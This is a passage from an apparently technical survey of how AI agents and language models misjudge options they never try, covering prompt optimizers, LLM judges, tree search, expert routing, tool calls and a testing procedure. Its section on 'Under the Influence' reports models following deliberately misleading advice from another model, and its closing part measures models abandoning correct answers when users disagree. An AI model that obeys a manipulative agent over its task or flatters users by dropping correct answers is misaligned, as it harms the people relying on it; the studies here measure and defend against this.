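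Choosing an option reveals that its estimate was inflated only if the agent then gets new evidence about that option. Hu and Tang studied programs that often get no such evidence. In their experiments, Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the program scored four new versions on a small set of test items, which stayed the same throughout, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other items.

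With 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the program's own test than on the researchers' items. With 256 test items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. This difference is selection error, which remained because the program never retested its chosen instructions on new items.

A winning version's inflated score may also make the program reject later improvements, since a new version has to beat a score that was partly luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would resemble a spurious counterfactual, because one wrong estimate would keep the program from adopting better versions. The evidence for it is indirect. With 16 test items, the gains of versions that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh items, as expected if those versions had to beat an inflated score.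 But few of the rejected versions were real improvements, and drawing new test items in every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

A common fix is to choose an option with one set of data and estimate its value with another. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses this method to check whether a prompt optimizer had discarded a better prompt than the one it kept. The paper picks the best of 5 to 17 prompts on one half of the data, values it on the other half, and averages the results over 200 splits. Using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the loss from discarding a better prompt. The estimated loss was practically zero, at −0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

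Hu and Tang likewise found that 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Using separate data to decide which versions to keep worked less well. Over whole runs, a rule that chose a version on half of the items and confirmed the choice on the other half did no better than keeping the highest-scoring version.

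### Whether separate values fit together

Comparing separate estimates also assumes that they are on the same scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item, and they asked how much the price of one of two items would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

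The answers should agree. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one room and $240 for another, and both cost $200, then raising the price of the better room by $60 should make the person indifferent. The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times, in separate calls without access to the others, and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. They then looked for a set of dollar values, one per item, that would reproduce the averages.

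For five of the models, no such set existed in any of the nine groups of questions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled one out in four groups. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the separate values and the direct comparison clearly favored different offers.

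The result is inconsistency rather than selection error, because the researchers analyzed all the answers instead of picking the highest, and repeating the questions would not remove it. No estimate could have been self-fulfilling, since nobody acted on the answers. The study does not show which kind of question comes closer to what the person wants, or whether people would be more consistent.

### Scoring options one at a time or together

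Showing a model both options at once might avoid the problem of scale. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared this with scoring each answer separately, on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using GPT-5 as the judge and existing quality scores as the standard. It measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved.

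| Method | Pairs the judge tied | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Compare the two answers directly | 3.9% | 61.2% |

Most of the difference came from ties. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so answers of different quality often got the same score. Among the tied pairs where one answer was better by the standard, the direct comparison almost always produced a winner, and that winner was the better answer 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect many differences that did not show up in its separate scores.

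The advantage didn't hold in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, where comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and these easy cases raised the overall figures.

Direct comparison can also suggest differences that aren't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller OpenAI models gave pairs of answers separate scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the models had to pick a winner, their choice often changed if the researchers repeated the question. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where the answer with the lower separate score wins the direct comparison. It also documents cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which leave a selector with no best option.

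These experiments show that two ways of asking can give inconsistent results. Landesberg's data included quality scores for both rejected and chosen answers, so a mistake about an answer could be detected even if that answer was rejected. Comparing options jointly also reduces isolation, because the judge sees an option's rival while judging it. None of the experiments tests whether seeing the rival lets the judge reason from the choice it is about to make.

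### Letting branches share what they find

Other experiments let branches share information while they are still working. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), branches working on the same problem stop at regular intervals, write short summaries and receive some of the other branches' summaries. Sharing is meant to help a branch recover from a bad start, which it has trouble doing alone. When the researchers forced a 14-billion-parameter model to continue from the first 15% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 19.88 points. With shared summaries, it fell by only 7.81.

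Sharing also raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a larger model, from 67.39% to 72.00% on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The benefit was smaller when branches voted. On three sets of mathematics problems, sharing raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model's individual branches from 53.33% to 60.90%, but that of a vote among 32 branches only from 66.67% to 67.78%. This is probably because voting among isolated branches had already corrected many of the same errors, while sharing made the branches more alike.

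The timing of sharing also matters. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 branches of a small Qwen model on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The branches added their findings to a common pool, and the experiment varied when they could start reading it.

| Start of sharing | 2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 53.05% | 63.37% |
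| After new findings fell to 40% of their initial rate | 58.35% | 66.79% |
| After new findings fell to 30% of their initial rate | 53.94% | 59.67% |

Wang and colleagues think that sharing immediately makes the branches settle on similar approaches too soon. Waiting too long was about as harmful, presumably because the branches spent more of their effort rediscovering what others had found.

These results measure the repeated work and uncorrected mistakes that isolation causes. They don't fit any of the three kinds of error, because all the branches were solving the same problem, whose answer doesn't depend on which branch the selector relies on. The contents of the pool would matter more if each branch evaluated a different option. Wang and colleagues' pool holds both constraints and intermediate conclusions. The bakery's branches need to share constraints, such as the budget, but sharing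 conclusions would give each branch the others' estimates. A designer could try to share only the constraints, though neither experiment tests this.

### Search trees that a model scores itself

In tree search, a language model's own estimates determine which branches continue. In the best-known version, Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several next steps, scores them, and continues from those with the highest scores. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), for example, prompts a model for three candidate steps and then for a score from 0 to 10 for each.

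The scores can be wrong in either direction. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) reports that models tend to give mediocre steps "spuriously high absolute scores", and instead has the model rate how much each step improves on the one before. "Spuriously" here just means that the scores are too high. Since the search continues from a high-scoring step, later steps may reveal the mistake. *Agent Alpha* (2026), a system that operates computers, scores all the candidate steps together because separate scores drift in range and scale. Ford and colleagues measured the same inconsistency with prices.

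Low scores are more dangerous because a search guided by them may keep extending one branch and leave good ones unexplored. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) examined a search that used a version of LLaMA-3-8B, trained to estimate value, to score solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers sampled ten correct solutions to each problem and found that the scores of these solutions could differ widely. If the search abandoned a good branch because of its low score, that score would be spurious, like the estimate for option X after its unlucky first trial. The researchers could see that the low scores were wrong only because they had generated complete solutions outside the search.

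Li (2025), in *Chain-in-Tree*, found that much of this branching is unnecessary. In Li's method, a model judges at each step whether alternatives are worth considering, and the search branches only if they are. On two sets of mathematics problems, this cut the running time of three search methods by 75% to 85%, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Li measured efficiency and accuracy, so the results don't show whether the scores of the discarded branches were right.

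None of these experiments demonstrates a self-fulfilling estimate. Tree search comes closest, but a correct solution with a low score is still correct after the search abandons it, as an answer key can show. The van branch's pessimistic estimate was different because the bakery's own choice made the branch's assumption true. To find such an estimate in a language model, experimenters would have to make an option's value depend on what the model does later, change only what a branch assumes about that later choice, and carry out both the rejected plan and the chosen one.

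## Expert routing and tool calls in language models

Branches and search trees run on top of a language model, but selection also happens inside many models, where a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. A model that works as an agent also chooses whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. In both cases, nobody observes what the unused options would have produced.

### How a router picks experts

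A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, each layer instead has a pool of separate networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies several such models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs 8 experts per token in each layer.

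The router gives each expert *i* a score *sᵢ*, which it calculates from the token's internal representation *x*. The experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs *Eᵢ*(*x*):

*y* = Σ *gᵢ* × *Eᵢ*(*x*), where *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

Both sums cover only the selected experts, so the weights *gᵢ* add up to 1. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If those two returned the single numbers 10 and 20, the layer would output about 12.7, whatever the other two experts would have returned.

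An expert processes a token and does not estimate the value of any action, so it is not a module in the sense used so far. Routing resembles a decision because the router picks experts by score, much as a selector picks options by value. The resemblance is loose, because nobody trains the scores to predict a particular quantity. The router may also skip an expert for one token and use it for the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that different tokens can select different experts, so a batch of training text can use all of them.

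### How an early lead can last

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next token. The gradient gives the direction and size of each change. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient for a router's scores. It is zero for an unselected expert, and for a selected expert it depends on whether moving the layer's output toward that expert's output would reduce the loss.

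Suppose the right output in the example above was 5. Training then raises the score of the expert that returned 10 and lowers the score of the one that returned 20. Even if the third expert would have returned 5, this doesn't affect the gradient, because that expert never ran.

Some routers calculate weights over all the experts before selecting a few, so an unselected expert's score still changes slightly. *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, shows that these indirect changes do not depend on what the expert would have returned. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that a token also gives no direct gradient to the parameters of an expert it bypasses, although other tokens may train that expert.

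*Robust Experts* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which experts that receive more inputs early in training get more informative updates, become useful sooner, and so attract more inputs.

In an idealized two-expert example of the loop, expert A has a score of 0.1, expert B has a score of 0, and only the expert with the higher score runs. On a certain type of token, A starts with a loss of 1.0 and can reach 0.5 with training, while B starts at 0.8 and can reach 0.2. Each token that an expert processes reduces the gap between that expert's current loss and its minimum loss by 10%.

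| Tokens processed | A's loss | B's loss, unused | B's loss if B had run instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

B is better at the start and has more room to improve, but the router selects A every time. Because only one expert is selected, the formula gives A a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the loss doesn't change the scores. From the fifth token on, A is slightly better than the untrained B. An engineer who compared the two experts then would conclude that the router had been right to select A, but A is better because the router kept selecting it, which trained A and not B.

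Real routers are less rigid, partly because they use the same parameters for every token, so training on one token can change the scores for another. When several experts run, a poor one can also be replaced. In the example with four experts, training lowers the score of the expert that returned 20, and once that score falls below 0, the third expert runs instead.

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) analyze how long a neglected expert takes to recover in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. In their mathematical model, every expert contributes in proportion to its routing probability. When there are two experts and the neglected one has a steady advantage, its recovery time grows in inverse proportion to its initial probability. An expert that starts at 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 1%. If the experts keep training, neither probability falls to zero in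 the long run, but the imbalance can last a long time. A router that runs only the top few experts puts a neglected expert at a greater disadvantage, because a bypassed expert contributes nothing.

### Balanced use does not reveal what other experts would do

Without intervention, these models tend to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, according to *RouterInterp* (2026). Designers usually add a penalty for uneven use. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average routing probability, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts.

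In the two-expert example, the scores of 0.1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. All the tokens go to A, so the penalty is 2 × 1 × 0.525 = 1.05, compared with 1 for even use. Training reduces the penalty by lowering A's score relative to B's, until B overtakes A and gets some training. The penalty doesn't depend on B's loss, so it would push the scores in the same direction if that loss were 5 instead of 0.8. Yoon and colleagues point out that balancing methods in general can make the model run neglected experts more often, but don't show which experts would have done better on a particular token.

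Balancing penalties don't always make a network use its experts evenly, either. In *Robust Experts*, an image-recognition network with eight experts still underused some of them when trained with this kind of penalty. A penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its inputs, worked better.

Spreading inputs evenly across experts can also be worthless. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, point out that a router choosing uniformly at random would be perfectly balanced, but its choices would carry no information about the task. They instead rewarded a router for grouping examples that pull an expert's parameters in similar directions. On mixtures of text-classification tasks, this raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points over training on the task alone. Balancing penalties spread the load more evenly than this method did, but left the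 experts about as unspecialized as they were without the penalties.

### Running the experts that the router rejected

Researchers can run other experts on the same token, which ordinary training does not do. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the 8 experts chosen in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of 8, one set at a time, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the next token of the solution. The table groups the tokens by their average probability under the alternative sets.

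| Average under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best of 33 | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters on easy tokens. On the hardest ones, the router's set was the best of the 33 sets in only 0.8% of cases, compared with the 3% expected from picking a set at random. The researchers found a similar pattern in three other models.

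The gap of 20.4 points on the hardest tokens overstates what a better router could gain, because the researchers identified the best set by checking against the correct next token, which a router can't see. The router's set was also mediocre rather than terrible, ranking in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a random pick. Still, the result shows that the router's scores are a poor guide to which experts would help on hard tokens, as one would expect if training never compares the alternatives.

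Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, about 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer sets of experts that had done better in such comparisons. After retraining, two models solved slightly more competition problems when allowed several attempts. The researchers present this as evidence that better routes were available to the router, not as a practical improvement. On the original solutions, the retrained router chose the best set for 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%, but the gap between its choices and the best sets did not shrink.

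Other methods supply the missing evidence during the main training. *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces Default MoE, which keeps a running average of each expert's past outputs. When the router doesn't select an expert, the method uses that average in place of the expert's output, so every expert affects the router's gradient without having to run. In a model with 2 billion parameters and eight experts, one of which ran for each token, this raised the average benchmark score from 42.2 to 43.4. The method needed 9% fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy in predicting text, and processed tokens less than 2% more slowly.

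The average covers only tokens that the router sent to the expert. If an expert has handled mostly computer code, its average output reflects what it does with code and may be a poor estimate of what it would do with a poem. Panda and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out on average, but this requires the tokens an expert processed to be representative of those it didn't.

Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with *DenseMixer*, a method for the later stages of training. It runs every expert on every token but uses the unselected experts' outputs only to compute the router's gradient. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the text-generation settings. The method needed 1.46 times as much computation for this model. Across the models and datasets tested, training took 9% to 33% longer.

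In an experiment on a smaller model, most of the gain came from the gradient. Running all the experts while keeping the usual gradient raised the average score from 35.44 to 36.12, and using their outputs in the gradient raised it to 38.35. However, *DenseMixer* fixes only half of the loop, because the unselected experts' parameters still aren't updated on the token. In the two-expert example, the router's gradient would reflect that B was better at the start, but B would improve only once the router began to select it.

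Running a sample of the inactive experts takes less computation than running all of them. *TradingMoE* (2026), a model for financial markets, runs a few chosen at random during training. It then raises or lowers each one's score according to whether swapping it in for the weakest selected expert would reduce the loss. Its mathematical analysis shows that the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average update from all the inactive experts.

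Designers can also make the router explore. When *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added random noise to the router's scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model generally used its experts more evenly. But exploration reveals little if the choice of experts barely changes the output. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models with shared experts, which process every token and dominate the result. Running 10 experts instead of 6 improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 0.87 to 2.23 points in models without shared experts. In models with shared experts, the effect ranged from an improvement of 0.58 points to a worsening of 0.03. Because forcing more exploration can make training unstable, the researchers instead reduced the number of experts that effectively compete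 for each token, which improved both performance measures in their largest model.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model and calls external tools for it. Choosing a tool is closer to an ordinary decision than choosing an expert. Before calling a tool, the model needs some estimate of what the call would return and whether the result would be worth the cost.

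Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly by itself, and a lookup tool is right 95% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.1, calling the tool is worth 0.85 and answering alone is worth 0.70. But if the model's estimate of the tool's accuracy is only 75%, its estimated value for calling is 0.65. The model then answers alone and loses 0.15 on average, and nothing in the task corrects its estimate.

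A model that overestimates a tool makes a needless call, but it then gets a result it can check. A wrong estimate is more serious for some kinds of tool than for others.

A tool that reports on the outside world, such as a weather service, returns the same forecast whether or not the model plans to call it. If the model doesn't call the service, it won't see the forecast, but not calling cannot make a wrong guess about the forecast true. An engineer can check the guess with a single call after the task is over.

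**A simulator that needs the agent's future plans.** Suppose an agent runs a warehouse that earns $9,000 a month with its current supplier. Switching suppliers would bring in $12,000 a month if the agent also renegotiated its delivery contract, and $7,000 if it didn't. The agent has to specify in the simulator's input whether it will renegotiate. It has never renegotiated, because it has never switched, so it enters "no renegotiation". The simulator correctly returns $7,000 for that input, so the agent keeps its supplier and doesn't renegotiate, which makes its pessimistic assumption true. Running the simulator both with and without renegotiation would reveal the $12,000.

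If an agent asks another model "Is there any reason not to keep our current supplier?", the wording reveals which option it prefers. Suppose the agent is 60% confident in that option and believes that the second model is right 80% of the time. If the second model agrees, Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%. But if the second model would have endorsed whichever option the agent seemed to favor, its agreement only reflects the agent's own opinion, and the confidence should have stayed at 60%. The agent can reduce this risk by asking about each option in a separate call, in neutral words.

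### Valuing advice correctly and following it anyway

An accurate estimate helps little if it doesn't affect the choice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent advice at every step. It was instructed to help in some runs and to mislead in others.

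Without advice, the models succeeded in 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Good advice raised the success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 40.6. The models did not choose whether to consult the advisor, so these figures measure how they used advice, not whether they sought it at the right times.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (the best possible action). The average rating was −0.473 for bad advice and 0.537 for good advice. The models could generally tell the two apart when asked, yet bad advice still misled them. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust. In the terms used for modular agents, the module worked but the selector didn't use its estimates. The experiment doesn't show whether the models form such estimates unprompted.

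The researchers then built a harness that separates the two jobs. One call to the model extracts the advised action from the message. A second rates that action without seeing the message, and a third chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating. A number λ, which starts at 0.5, represents how useful the advisor seems, and a fixed number τ represents how capable the agent is by itself. When the advice conflicts with the agent's own choice, the agent follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ.

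With the researchers' settings, a first rating of *v* changes λ to 0.5 + *v*²/4 if *v* is positive and to 0.5 − *v*²/4 if it is negative. The average rating for good advice raises λ only to about 0.57. If τ is 0.7, roughly the models' success rate without advice, the first rating must exceed 0.89 for the agent to change its mind. The harness therefore makes the agent cautious about good advice as well as bad.

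Compared with no safeguard, the harness raised success under bad advice by 36.4 points and lowered it under good advice by 17.2. By these averages, the harness raises overall success when more than about a third of the advice is bad. Simply warning the model that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 points under bad advice and lowered it by 15.6 under good advice.

With the harness, the agent's success rate was about 4 points below its unadvised rate when the advice was bad and about 3 points above it when the advice was good. An agent that ignored all advice would have done about as well on average. With only 24 tasks, differences this small are weak evidence, but they suggest that the harness protected the agent largely by making it ignore the advisor.

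### Which cases are spurious counterfactuals

The warehouse simulator meets the definition most fully. Its $7,000 estimate is wrong about what the agent could earn by switching, and it leads the agent to make the choice that keeps the estimate's assumption true. The second model's answer also qualifies if it undervalues an option because the caller seems likely to reject it, and the caller then rejects it and never sees the result. Both examples are constructed, and none of the experiments on routing or advice tested them.

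A model's underestimate of a weather service or lookup tool is a spurious counterfactual in a weaker sense. Not calling the tool hides evidence that the estimate is wrong, but only until the task ends, and it doesn't make the estimate true.

Expert routing resembles a spurious counterfactual but is not one, because a router's score is not a statement about what would happen if the agent took an action. However, the feedback loop during training has the same form and can even make a poor choice of expert look right. After training, the router's parameters are fixed. A bad score is then an ordinary error, because it persists whichever experts run.

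The models that followed bad advice fit the definition least. It describes an agent that avoids a good option because of a wrong estimate, but these models took a bad option even though their ratings of the advised actions were mostly right.

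## Testing an agent for spurious estimates

The experiments on branches, routers and advice were not designed to find spurious estimates. To find one, a tester has to show that an estimate affects the choice, that it is wrong, and that it stays wrong because of the choice. Five steps can establish this, but at each step a more ordinary fault can produce the same result.

### Step 1: Check that the estimates drive the choice

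An agent that ignores its estimates can reject a good option without having a spurious estimate. Similarly, some models correctly rated advice as bad but followed it anyway. If the agent has separate modules, the tester can raise the rejected option's estimate above its rival's and see whether the selector switches. If it doesn't, and the tester changed the number that the selector receives, correcting the module won't help.

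Such a number is not directly visible in a language model. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for one inside three models. In one task, Grid, the model crosses a 5 × 5 map to reach a goal but sees only the neighboring cells. In the other, WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. The researchers trained a probe, a linear formula that reads the relative worth of the available actions from the model's hidden state before it answers. They compared the action the probe ranked highest with the one the model preferred, and later edited the hidden state to steer the model toward the probe's top-ranked action.

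| Task and model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong | Result before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% of maps solved |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 average reward |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
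| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

In at least a third of the cases in every row, the model ranked a worse action above a better one, although its hidden state contained enough information to rank them correctly. The probe learned from the right answers, so it may have combined facts that the model never combines. Luo and colleagues reply that the probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour and the plain distance to the goal was misleading.

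In the steering experiments, pushing the hidden state in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. A tester who had tried only this method might have wrongly concluded that the probe's values play no part in the choice. The researchers then gave the model pairs of Grid prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and recorded how the hidden state changed along with the probe's values. Edits based on these changes, and on similar comparisons between products in WebShop, shifted the model's preferences more reliably, mainly in the later layers. Random edits of the same size did not do so consistently.

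A positive result isn't conclusive either. Blocking a cell may change more than the values in the hidden state, so an edit based on that change could push the model directly toward an action. The Grid gains also come from only 100 maps, and some of the improvement may be due to the steering program replacing moves into known obstacles with valid ones.

### Step 2: Run every option and compare

If a program can save and restore the state of the environment, the tester can record the agent's estimate for each option, run each option from the same starting point, and compare the results with the estimates.

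A selector tends to reject options whose estimates are too low by chance, so rejected options can do better than their estimates even when those estimates aren't spurious. Over all the options together, however, random errors cancel. When estimates are spurious, those for rejected options are too low, while those for chosen options are roughly right because experience has corrected them. A module that is pessimistic about everything undervalues both chosen and rejected options.

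In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an agent without retraining it, and they recorded what the rejected options earned. In their main experiment, the agent plays Craftax, a survival game. At intervals, the program saves the game, lets the agent continue in seven separate copies for 20 steps each, scores the seven results, and resumes from the end of the highest-scoring one. Either a language model scores each continuation from a description, or a formula adds the reward earned to a forecast by the agent's critic, a network trained to predict future reward.

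The researchers then audited the language models' scores by calculating rank correlations within each decision. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Language model | Correlation with reward earned | Correlation with critic's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The correlations of about 0.5 do not measure forecasting skill, because the language models scored continuations that had already happened, using descriptions that included the reward. The models weren't simply copying the reward, though. When the researchers removed it from the descriptions given to Qwen-2.5-14B, the agent's total reward did not measurably fall. The correlations near zero show that the models' scores and the critic's differed on which continuation ended in the most promising position, but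 not which were right, because nobody ran the rejected continuations any further.

The study also found several ways in which such a comparison can mislead:

- **Luck.** In 84.9% of decisions, all seven copies began with the same action, so their results differed mostly by chance. When the researchers gave every copy the same random events, the average gap between the best result and the mean fell from 0.455 to 0.142. A tester should therefore run each option several times, or use the same random events for all of them.
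- **Restarts.** In a game with short episodes, many copies finished early, restarted automatically and went on collecting reward. This raised the measured gap from about 0.02 to 2.19 until the researchers corrected it.
- **Short runs.** In 60.8% of decisions, all seven copies earned the same reward within the 20 steps, but the critic's forecasts for them nearly always differed. An option that pays off later would look no better than its rivals.

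### Step 3: Tell the module what the agent will choose

An estimate can be wrong and influence the agent's choice without depending on that choice. To check for dependence, the tester asks for the estimate first without mentioning the decision, then after stating that the agent will reject the option, and finally after stating that the agent will take it. If the answers differ, the estimate depends on the choice.

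But the news may be legitimate evidence. A selector that has read a safety report may reject an option for a reason the module doesn't know, and the rejection is then evidence about the option, just as a decision to flip coin B was evidence that the coin was good. The tester can rule this out by stating that the decision was made by lottery, since a lottery's result is unrelated to the merits of the options.

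Language models may also become more confident in an answer merely because they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it, and sometimes adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the model its answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

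The effect largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model also did more than copy the displayed answer. On a simple task about even numbers, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had substituted a wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when they displayed its real answer.

A module with this bias would raise its estimate for any option it believed the agent had chosen. A self-fulfilling estimate instead changes because the module infers from the choice what the agent will do next. In the bakery example, the van's estimate might rise from $50,000 to $90,000 on news of the purchase because a bakery with a van would hire drivers. The tester can separate the two causes by stating in every version of the question that the bakery will hire drivers if it buys the van. If the estimate still changes with the lottery's result, the module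 is probably biased toward chosen options.

*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that a tester could adapt. The prompt describes two options, names the one selected, and asks for an assessment of either the selected or the rejected one. It also tells the model not to let the selection influence its assessment. That instruction may hide the effect, so the tester should run the test both with and without it.

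### Step 4: Change the default, the labels and the order

A low estimate may reflect where an option appears in the prompt. The tester therefore reverses the order, swaps the labels and changes which option is pre-selected. A spurious estimate should stay with its option when the order or labels change. If the low value moves with the position or label instead, the presentation caused it.

Order effects can be large. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of products when the products matched on other features, and they usually favored the one they viewed second. In a card-deck game described in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), occasional shuffling reduced the effect of order but didn't eliminate it. A tester can instead present every order equally often and compare the estimates.

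The wording of a default matters too. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models in two games. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. The researchers pre-filled an amount and described it in four ways. One pre-filled amount, 26, had no strategic justification.

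With a neutral description, GPT-5.4 gave the number 26 a probability of 27%. When the prompt described the number as pre-filled and said the player could keep it or choose another, the probability rose to 88%. The same change raised Qwen3.5-9B's probability from 27% to 90%, while a sentence inviting the model to select any number it preferred lowered the probability to zero. A tester who used only one wording could therefore reach very different conclusions about these models depending on which wording they chose. Defaults had less influence when the models had three options instead of 31, which is closer to an agent comparing a few plans.

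These studies measured choices, not estimates. If a module's estimate changes with the default, the module may be using the default as advice or as a sign of what the agent is about to do. Step 3 tests for the second kind of dependence. A bias from presentation can also become a spurious estimate if the agent learns only from the options it takes.

### Step 5: Force the rejected option

Finally, the tester overrides the selector, runs the rejected option to the end and records the result. Unlike the short runs in step 2, this run includes everything the agent does afterwards. If the option repeatedly does better than its estimate, and the estimate rises once the module has the results, then rejecting the option may have kept the module from getting evidence that its estimate was too low.

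The tester should first force only the option and leave later decisions to the agent. If the bakery is forced to buy the van, then hires drivers and earns $90,000, the estimate of $50,000 was wrong. But the bakery might still not hire drivers and earn $50,000, which would make the estimate seem accurate. Forcing the hiring as well shows what the van could have earned with better later decisions.

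Luo and colleagues obtained their WebShop values by making the model click each product, letting it choose its own actions from there 40 times, and averaging the rewards. A good product therefore gets a low value if the model tends to shop badly after clicking on it.

### How well models predict their own behavior

Such repeated runs use a lot of resources, and it would be easier to ask the model what it would do after the forced choice. A module has to make the same prediction when it estimates a rejected option, and also when it has just learned, in step 3, that the agent will take its option.

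In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions with 12 models and nine sets of behavioral tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, in each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between various predictions and the measured rates.

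| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
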